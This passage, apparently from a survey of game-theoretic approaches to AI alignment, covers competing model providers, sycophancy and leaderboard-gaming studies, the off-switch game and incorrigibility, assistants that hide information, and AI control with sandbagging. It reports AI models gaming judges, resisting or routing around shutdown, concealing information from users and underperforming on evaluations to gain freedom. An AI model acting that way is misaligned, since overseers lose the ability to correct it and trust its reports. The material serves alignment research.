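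One of their examples is a doctor choosing between medical models made by rival drug companies. Suppose each patient needs either drug A or drug B, with both equally likely, and the doctor gets a payoff of 1 for prescribing the right one and 0 otherwise. Each company also cares about the patient, so it receives the doctor's payoff, but it gains another 2 when she prescribes its own drug and loses 2 when she prescribes its rival's. If u is the doctor's payoff and b is company A's commercial gain or loss, the companies' payoffs are u + b and u − b, which average to u.

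| What the doctor does | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribes A | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Always prescribes B | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Prescribes the right drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each model always recommends its maker's drug, and the doctor follows company A's model. Company B's payoff is −1.5, but it could get 1 by releasing a model that always recommends the right drug, because the doctor would switch to it. Company A could not then win her back with a biased model. The doctor therefore gets what a fully aligned model would have given her, even though each company would rather sell its own drug to everyone.

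The general proof uses the same reasoning. Let V be the user's average payoff at a Nash equilibrium and V\* her average payoff with a fully aligned model. Let B and B\* be the average values of b in those two cases. If V were less than V\*, either company could attract the user by releasing the aligned model. At equilibrium neither company gains by doing so, which means that

$$V+B\ge V^*+B^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad V-B\ge V^*-B^*.$$

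Adding the two inequalities cancels the biases and leaves V ≥ V\*, which contradicts the assumption. The user's payoff therefore cannot be lower than with the aligned model.

With more companies, the biases need not cancel in a simple average. It is enough that some weighted combination of the companies' payoffs Uᵢ, with no negative weights, comes within ε of the user's payoff for every action a and state of the world y:

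$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here the weights add up to one and c is any constant. The user then gets at least V\* − 2ε at every equilibrium, even if nobody knows the weights.

In the example with two drug companies, u is the common-interest part of their payoffs and b is the zero-sum part, as in Kalai and Kalai's decomposition. The conflict over b helps the doctor because the losing company can gain by offering her better advice.

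### When the biases point the same way

Competition may not help if the companies share a bias. Suppose 60% of patients need a drug, and each company gains 1 when the doctor makes the right decision and 2 whenever she prescribes the drug. If neither company's model gives useful advice, she does best by prescribing to everyone. She is then right 60% of the time, and each company averages 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 per patient. If one company released an honest model, she would always be right, but each company would average only 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. Neither company therefore has a reason to release one, and adding more companies with the same bias would not change this.

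Opposite biases are also not enough if the companies ignore each other, because the benefit comes from each side responding to what the other reveals. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's payoff is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, so the condition holds. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer makes half the guilty defendants look the same as the innocent ones, and the judge, who acquits when the odds are even, acquits everyone in that mixed group. She is right two thirds of the time, the same as if she had convicted every defendant without listening.

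### Many users and personalised models

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. It finds that the result depends on whether companies can offer each user a different model.

Suppose two users each want to know the answer to a question and will choose a safe option if they don't learn it. Company 1 gains 0.25 if user 1 gets the answer right and 0.75 if user 2 chooses the safe option. Company 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each company has to offer both users the same model, an informative model gives both of them the answer, and each company gets 0.25. If neither model is informative, both users choose the safe option and each company gets 0.75. So neither company will release an informative model, and both users stay uninformed.

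With personalised models, company 1 can gain 0.25 by informing only user 1, and company 2 can gain the same amount by informing only user 2. Both users then learn the answer, and each company ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.75. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but this time the users benefit from it.

More generally, Collina and colleagues proved that every user of personalised models does about as well at any equilibrium as she would with a fully aligned model that has only the information the relevant companies share. The proof assumes that each company's payoff splits into a separate part for each user, and that each user's payoff is close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. The guarantee still holds if a new user arrives whose preferences break the condition.

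A model shared by everyone needs a stronger condition, in which each company's payoff is itself close to a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs. The company then cannot gain much from a change that hurts every user. The two drug companies would not meet this condition, because each can gain from a worse prescription.

Both papers tested whether such combinations exist, though not with competing companies. In one test, the first paper used 100 rewordings of a prompt to produce 100 sets of film ratings from a language model. The best weighted combination predicted people's average ratings with about 75% less squared error than the best single set, while a simple average did worse than the best set. The second paper compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of American demographic groups. Combinations again matched people's answers better than any single model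 did, but they fitted some groups less well, including people who described themselves as very conservative.

These results measure average error over the questions tested, whereas the theorems require a limit on the worst error. They also measure the models' answers, which may differ from what the models' makers want users to do.

### Why the theory and the simulation disagree

The user in the theory knows how each model behaves. If a model often invented product details, she would discount its claims or choose another model. El and Zou's customers saw only one pair of pitches and knew nothing about either seller's record.

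The theory also requires the user to draw correct conclusions from what she knows. One version lets her occasionally choose a worse action, but her beliefs must still be accurate. The simulated customers, one of whom was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, instead reacted to the wording in character.

The sellers' biases did not offset each other in the simulation, because both pitches came from the same model and training rewarded the same kinds of exaggeration in both. Neither seller could reply to the other, so nobody gained by pointing out an invented detail.

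The customers' lack of knowledge probably matters most. Sellers who care only about being chosen don't fit the drug-company model, but they would still have to offer good value to a buyer who knew exactly how each one behaved. The theory is therefore a better description of a company that tests several models carefully before signing a contract than of someone choosing between two unfamiliar answers.

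### What leaderboards and products show

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes before learning which models they were. Hiding the names stops people from voting on a company's reputation, but it also stops them from using what they know about a model's past reliability.

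Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings influence which models people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets, and ultimately its revenue. They also found that dishonest providers could raise a model's rank considerably without improving the model.

Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some providers had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which summarises their findings, adds that proprietary models appeared in more contests, which gave their makers more data and encouraged them to fit their models to the site. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of these problems is disputed.

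Votes still carry information about quality. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people compared answers from ten models, and the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with their progress on standard benchmarks. But the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Longer answers may sometimes have been better, so the 72% does not measure only a bias toward length. A provider competing for these votes has reason to improve its answers, and may also have reason to lengthen them.

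Flattery is a good test of whether providers' biases offset each other. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions on tasks such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. After saying which way they were leaning, some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that this degree of bias was typical. On average, then, the available models are biased towards agreeing with the user, and switching providers may not correct for it.

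People nevertheless seemed to benefit from the advice, apparently because the useful information outweighed the flattery. The advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer.

Competition also did not seem to make flattery worse. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to flatter people more, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

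Votes from other settings suggest that people reward some agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, and found that the preferred answers were slightly more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so much of this preference may be reasonable. The paper also cites evidence that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships, where a one-sided account is hard to check.

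Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as flattering as people like. Their experiment compared the ordinary chatbot only with a more flattering one, so it doesn't show whether a company would gain or lose customers by offering a less flattering model.

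## Can training put people and AI on the same side?

Preference games, red-teaming, debate and market competition all use opposition to get better behaviour from AI. Another line of work tries to remove the conflict between people and the AI system. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, states this as a design rule in its entry *Non-adversarial principle*: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

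According to the principle, if such a system has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the system want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. (In this literature, an AI "wants" an outcome if it tends to choose actions that bring it about.) Similarly, if a system isn't ready to act on the internet, designers should start by building one that wouldn't try to act there even if it had access.

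The main reason is that a planning system searches for actions that achieve its goal, and if a barrier stands in the way, the search will include ways around it. The designers are safe only if they thought of all of those ways, and they can't be confident of that when the system may search better than they do. They also chose to run the program, so any computing power it uses to search for ways to defeat them is wasted, even if it finds none. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator that cools the bread down again.

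The principle still allows safeguards as a second line of defence. A nuclear power plant has a containment shell even though its reactor is designed not to melt down. Similarly, designers should keep an unfinished system off the internet, but their plan shouldn't depend on that barrier. If the system tried to escape, they should look for the assumption that had failed, even if the barrier held.

Following the principle is difficult because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot cannot fetch coffee if someone turns it off. Simple fixes tend to create new versions of the problem. An AI that wants its shutdown button to exist may still want nobody to press it. If it wants people to be able to press the button whenever they choose, it may try to influence their choice. If it wants to shut down once they press it, it may first build another system to fetch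 the coffee. Arbital calls implementing the principle a "major open problem".

### When the goal is a high score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some designs create an unnecessary conflict. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Like any grader, this one will overrate some plans. If the grader predicts that a useless plan would produce a trillion diamonds, the actor will choose that plan over one that would really produce a million. So the actor looks for the grader's mistakes while the developers try to remove them.

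The problem gets worse as the actor considers more plans. If one plan in a million gets the top grade by mistake, an actor that compares three random plans has about a 3 in a million chance of finding one, while an actor that compares ten million will almost certainly find one. This tendency for the highest-rated option to be overrated is called the optimizer's curse. A capable actor that understands the grader could find such plans more easily by working out where the grader makes mistakes.

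Turner illustrates the difference with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first values hard work, and the second wants whatever his mother would rate most highly. Both study at first. As the second child learns more about his mother, he finds ways to raise her rating that have nothing to do with studying, while the first child has no reason to look for them.

Turner objects to a model that ends up caring about a grader's scores themselves. He doesn't object to evaluating plans, since someone who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't trying to achieve the highest possible rating. He also accepts using a grader in training, because training on its scores might lead a model to care about diamonds instead. The distinction between learning from scores and caring about them matters for methods that train on a judge's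 verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a solver trained without a critic learned to write comments in the judge's voice, but we can't tell from this whether the judge's approval had become its goal or it had just picked up a habit that training rewarded.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the hard part is giving an AI the right values. Suppose that during training the AI puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The AI may learn to value pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them as hard as Turner's actor pursues grades. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor cannot exploit its mistakes. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan and even the actor's training history. He considers oversight methods such as debate useful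 either way, because developers also need them to instil the right values.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that giving the AI its own values only hides the conflict. The AI's concept of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. If so, the programmer may think the AI is exploiting a loophole when the AI thinks it has found a clever new way to make diamonds. The AI and the programmer still disagree, even though no part of the AI is working against another. Byrnes also thought that Turner's objection applied mainly to simple graders that never improve and have to judge an enormous range of plans. After they discussed it, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and said he meant agents whose main or only goal is the grader's output.

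Turner and Shah still disagree about how much harm a small error would do. Turner expects an agent with roughly the right values to avoid plans that exploit flaws in its own judgment, because they would produce fewer diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high grades would look for flaws to exploit. But this avoidance protects people only from errors the agent would recognise, and an agent that values pictures of diamonds wouldn't see anything wrong. The debate rests on thought experiments and leaves open whether it is easier to instil good values or to build a grader that the AI cannot fool.

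### One payoff that only the person knows

Assistance games take a different approach. The AI shares the person's payoff but is uncertain what it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the reward at time t as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the AI's actions, and θ is the goal. The two players try to maximise the average total reward,

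$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right],$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The AI never observes θ and has to infer it from what the person does.

This is a common-interest game. The payoff depends on the person's real goal, so the AI gains nothing by fooling her, whereas in RLHF it can gain reward by fooling a rater. The AI also has a reason to ask questions, since understanding her goal better raises the payoff for both.

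### Why an AI might keep its off-switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, to study shutdown. An AI is considering an action but doesn't know whether a person would want it. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the AI off.

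Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Let ε be the probability that the overseer makes the wrong decision.

| AI's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 6 |
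| Defer to an overseer who can err | 10(1 − ε) | −12ε | 6 − 10.8ε |

Deferring to a perfect overseer yields a payoff 4.8 higher than acting, which equals the harm she prevents (0.4 × 12). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The AI defers because it learns about their shared payoff from her decision, not because a separate rule tells it to obey.

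If the overseer can make mistakes, deferring beats acting only if 6 − 10.8ε is more than 1.2, so ε must be below about 0.44. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin gives an average of 0.6, half of what acting at once would give, and her decisions carry no information about whether the action is good.

The AI tolerates fewer mistakes from its overseer as it becomes more confident that its action is good. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.95, it should defer only if the overseer errs less than about 6% of the time. At 0.99, the limit is about 1.2%. If it is certain, it should act rather than defer whenever the overseer has any chance of erring. Refusing to defer can be sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

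They assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, whereas the calculation above uses the same error rate for good and bad actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error and shows that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. An AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will defer more but be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss of usefulness was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from. They also note that, in their game, the AI can learn about the overseer's goal only from her decision. If it could also learn about her goal in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

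### When the AI's model is wrong

All these calculations use the AI's own beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the AI may treat a correct order to stop as the overseer's mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined this with a small game. ("Incorrigible" here describes an AI that doesn't let people correct it or switch it off.)

The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. In 10% of cases, the programmers have also made a sign error, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says. In 5% of all cases, the AI has this error and the risky action harms the person, which contributes −2.5 to her average payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive average payoff. Adding an off-switch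 doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

Carey then considered several remedies:

- **The programmers force the AI to obey every shutdown order.** The person can order the safe action and switch the AI off if it does something else, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can press the switch, the faulty version takes that route.
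- **The AI gets a large reward for shutting down.** It no longer avoids the switch, but it shuts down even when it is working properly, so the person gets nothing.
- **The AI gets the same reward for shutting down as for continuing.** If avoiding the switch costs the AI slightly, it doesn't avoid it. If avoiding the switch brings a slight benefit, perhaps because the AI can use its parts for something else, the problem returns.

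Carey concluded that designers need a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify and would still work if they had made serious errors elsewhere. The AI should have no incentive to remove it. Arbital similarly recommends keeping a safeguard in reserve and building an AI that doesn't oppose it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to build such an incentive directly. It proves that a small set of separate payoffs guarantees that an AI accepts correction in one version of the off-switch game. The switch counts as working only if the AI ends up off after the AI waits and the person tells it to stop. The guarantee applies to an agent that has those payoffs, so developers would still need a way to train one.

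An AI can also have the right set of possible goals but the wrong model of how people act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block has to go at the side for shape 1, but can go at the side or on top for shape 2. The robot assumes that she places blocks as she would if working alone.

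If the robot's initial probability for shape 1 is b and the person puts a block at the side, the probability rises to 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.25, for example, it rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts the final block on top and completes shape 2. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes shape 2. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants shape 1 cannot get it, even though the robot is trying to help her.

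The problem disappears if the robot expects the person to choose informative moves. It can then infer from a block at the side that she wants shape 1, because she would have put the block on top if she had wanted shape 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning finds the best joint strategy in games where a single move can identify each goal. Earlier researchers worried that such a robot would misread people who were not trying to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would at least respond more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

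### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the shared payoff if the code runs. If it doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

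| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an overall average of 1. But if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Under the best strategy, the AI therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

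The AI would have no reason to bypass her if it could tell her which code it had. She would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that the AI can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers. But giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange only short messages can make the AI defer less often.

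*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) examines whether an AI that shares a person's goal would ever hide information from her. Sometimes the shared goal makes the AI more open. In one example, an assistant tries to install software that a person needs for an experiment, and the installation fails half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. The assistant does best by turning on the log that shows whether the installation succeeded, because the person then runs the experiment only when it will work. RLHF, however, can reward an assistant for hiding error messages, because they make its work look worse.

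In other cases, a perfectly aligned assistant does best by hiding something. Emmons and colleagues give three kinds of example:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A person asks for a list of available software versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system but has no way to tell her, so it removes the others from the list.
- **To learn what she wants.** A person has to choose between two similar computers. The assistant makes one of them look like a different type, because her choice will show which type to pick for her later.
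- **To prevent mistakes.** A long manual says which of two settings is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. With the manual, the person makes more mistakes when the difference is small. In their example, the summary gives her an average payoff of about 3.93, compared with 3.86 for the manual.

The first two reasons disappear if the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, but in practice communication takes time and people misunderstand each other. The third can arise even if both have the same information. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. But people often won't know the strategy, and someone who discovers that an assistant has been altering what she sees may have no way to tell whether it was helping her.

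Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a team can fail because it lacks a shared understanding of what a warning means. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. It has detected that a bracket is giving way, which its human operator cannot see. It can go ahead or ask her to review the plan. The plan's payoff is 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and asking subtracts 100 from the payoff.

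The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it continue even if the robot asked. The robot expects this, and asking carries a penalty, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the plan and they would lose 100 instead of 840. Tong argues that this understanding can develop over repeated rounds, as the operator sees the results and learns what the robot's requests mean.

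### What assistants built this way can do

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very simple settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a plan of the house but the assistant cannot. Both receive a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each incorrect one.

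A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because it might give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. Even a small change from a shared payoff to separate ones can therefore create a conflict.

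The method that worked, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. The table compares it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, in tests where another model stands in for the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
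| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistants with real people, who rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. It also learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others with the same mistake.

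These results depended on a realistic model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. One trained only to build as well as possible finished 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people, and finished 44%. A realistic model of people is much harder to build for open-ended conversation than for stacking blocks.

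The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to help with a goal it cannot see, but it doesn't test what happens if designers give the assistant the wrong payoff. It also doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues found RLHF hard to apply to Minecraft and compared their method only with imitation and similar approaches.

They propose training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would know the real task. But the reward would again come from a judge, so the assistant could still gain by fooling it. In Minecraft, the program can compare each block with the plan, but most of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way.

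*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. The system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each one is. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks the question only if that improvement outweighs the burden on the user. By the same reasoning, the AI in the off-switch example should consult a perfect overseer as long as the burden on her is less than 4.8.

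On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, it often answered straight away if the user could easily correct it afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users in these tests, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test more realistic by giving REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers.

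*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains a coding assistant to leave people with as many useful choices as possible, without inferring their goals. The assistant learns to write code only as far as another model can predict it, then leaves the next design decision to the programmer. This removes the risk of confidently pursuing the wrong goal, but limits the assistant to the most predictable parts of the work.

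## Should overseers plan for an opponent when an AI's aims are unknown?

In an assistance game, the person and the AI have the same payoff. In AI control, researchers instead plan for the case in which the model works against its overseers, and look for safety measures that would still hold. They assume only that overseers can't rule out hostility, not that any particular model is hostile.

The best argument for planning for an opponent is that overseers don't need to know the model's aims. A model with bad aims has a reason to behave well while people are watching, so a safety measure that works only if the aims are good depends on something overseers can't easily check. A security level doesn't depend on the aims, because if overseers can limit the harm from a model that is trying to cause as much as possible, the same limit covers a model that is careless, confused or pursuing a goal nobody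 thought of.

The guarantee still depends on what the model can do, because overseers have to allow for every action it could take. It can also require burdensome precautions that prove mostly unnecessary if the model's aims turn out to be close to people's.

### What the guarantee costs

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use an example to study how much freedom to give an AI. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows it. People decide which actions to permit, and the AI picks one of them, a. People lose (a − θ)², while the AI loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the AI's bias, or how much higher it wants the action to be than people do.

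An AI that was a pure opponent would always pick the permitted action furthest from θ. Extra options could then only hurt people, so they should permit a single action. The best one is 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. People can guarantee this expected loss whatever the AI wants, but they gain nothing from what it knows.

Now suppose people know that the AI has a bias b between 0 and 1/2. If they let it do as it likes, it picks θ + b and they lose b². They do better by permitting any action up to 1 − b. The AI then picks θ + b as long as θ is below 1 − 2b, and 1 − b otherwise, so the expected loss is

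$$(1-2b)\,b^2+\int_{1-2b}^{1}(1-b-\theta)^2\,d\theta \;=\; b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3}.$$

At b = 0.1 this loss is 0.0087. Treating such a mildly biased AI as an opponent raises the loss to 1/12, nearly ten times as much. This extra loss shrinks as the bias grows. At b = 0.3 the loss with discretion is 0.054, and at b = 1/2 it is 1/12, the same as with no discretion. For larger biases, people should permit only one action, just as they would for an opponent, even though the AI isn't truly one.

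The answer may also depend on how much overseers delegate to the AI. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of task to a moderately misaligned AI if the AI is accurate enough, or can do enough that people can't, but delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

### When the AI may be a friend or an enemy

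Trusting the wrong AI also leads to large losses. An AI with a bias of 0.1 would never choose an action below 0.1, so people can forbid those actions as well without losing anything. The table compares the resulting range of permitted actions with a narrower range and with a single permitted action.

| Permitted actions | Expected loss if the bias is 0.1 | Expected loss if the AI is an opponent |
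|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.443 |

If the chance of an opponent is about 17%, the widest range and the single action are equally good on average, and the narrow range beats both, with an expected loss of about 0.062. Overseers should allow some discretion as long as the chance of an opponent is below about 49%. So a small chance of hostility is a reason to narrow the AI's options, but not to remove them all.

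*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a similar choice about how much information to give an AI. For example, a doctor gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each patient she treats unnecessarily. She knows that 40% of patients need treatment, but not which ones. She can show the AI some attribute of the patients and ask how it relates to their need for treatment. The AI is either fully aligned with her or exactly opposed, and its answer must be consistent with the 40% she already knows.

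Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the patients who need treatment are exactly those in the smaller group. An aligned AI reports this, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient on average. An opposed AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie matches the overall rate in her records. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

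She can limit the damage by showing the AI an attribute that picks out just under 20% of patients. The AI can't persuade her to treat the remaining 80% or so, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and that is more than the known total of patients who need it.

| What the AI sees | Best case, aligned AI | Worst case, opposed AI | Best choice if the chance of an opposed AI is |
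|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that divides patients 40 to 60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| An attribute that picks out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

To guarantee a worst case of 0, the doctor must give up everything the AI could have contributed. Hedging is useful here because the split between patients who need treatment and those who don't is fairly even. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds needed treatment, she should either trust the AI fully or not at all, switching at a probability of one half.

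These thresholds depend on both the AI's motives and luck. The best case assumes the attribute is as useful as it could be, and the worst case assumes it is as misleading as it could be. Fudenberg and Liang also leave out partly aligned AIs, for which the worst case may be much too pessimistic.

### When only the size of the bias is unknown

Uncertainty about how biased an AI is can cost much less than uncertainty about whether it is an enemy. Return to the first example and suppose the bias is either 0 or 0.2, with equal odds. Bergemann and colleagues proved that, when tests can't tell such AIs apart, people should set one upper limit for all of them:

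$$1-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}.$$

The result requires that no possible bias exceed this limit, which is about 0.86 here. The expected loss is 0.0154. If people knew which AI they had, the loss would average 0.0147, so not knowing adds less than 0.001. Treating both AIs as opponents would raise the loss to 0.083.

In the formula, a large average bias and a wide spread of possible biases are also interchangeable reasons for a tighter limit. But reducing one makes it more valuable to reduce the other. People give a better-aligned AI more freedom, so they have more to gain from knowing what it will do with it.

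### Can evaluations sort AIs by their aims?

An AI's abilities may be as uncertain as its aims. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide an ability during an evaluation but can't fake one it lacks. Deliberately underperforming is called sandbagging, and it benefits the AI if a lower score gives it more freedom.

In the paper's model, an AI with ability c can take any action up to c, and its bias depends on c. Overseers test the AI and then set a limit on its actions. The table uses formulas from the paper's illustrations to show two ways that bias might change with ability. The limits in the table are those that overseers would set if they knew everything.

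| How bias changes | Bias at ability 0.8 | Bias at ability 1 | Best limit at ability 0.8 | Best limit at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with ability | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rises with ability | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

If more capable AIs are less biased, overseers give the stronger AI a looser limit. The stronger AI then has no reason to sandbag, and the weaker one can't pass for it. Overseers do as well as if they had known the AI's aims, even though they tested only its abilities.

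If bias rises with ability, the stronger AI should face the tighter limit, but it can avoid that limit by scoring as badly as the weaker one. Overseers then can't do better than a single limit for everyone, so the evaluation doesn't help them. If bias instead peaks at intermediate ability, the best policy gives the intermediate AIs a common limit and the most capable ones a looser limit, because the most capable can prove their ability.

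The value of evaluations therefore depends on whether more capable AIs are better or worse aligned, which we can't learn from these scores. The case where they are worse aligned looks most like the one that worries AI control researchers. Giving the AI some discretion is still worthwhile in that case, but only because Bergemann and colleagues assume that the bias never exceeds 1/2. A purely adversarial AI would violate this assumption.

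### Can AIs discipline each other?

Limiting an AI's actions is a crude way to correct its bias. If designers can adjust its reward and know its bias b, they can subtract 2b from the reward for each unit of its action a, and the AI will then choose exactly θ. Designers don't know b, but they can learn it from two AIs with different biases.

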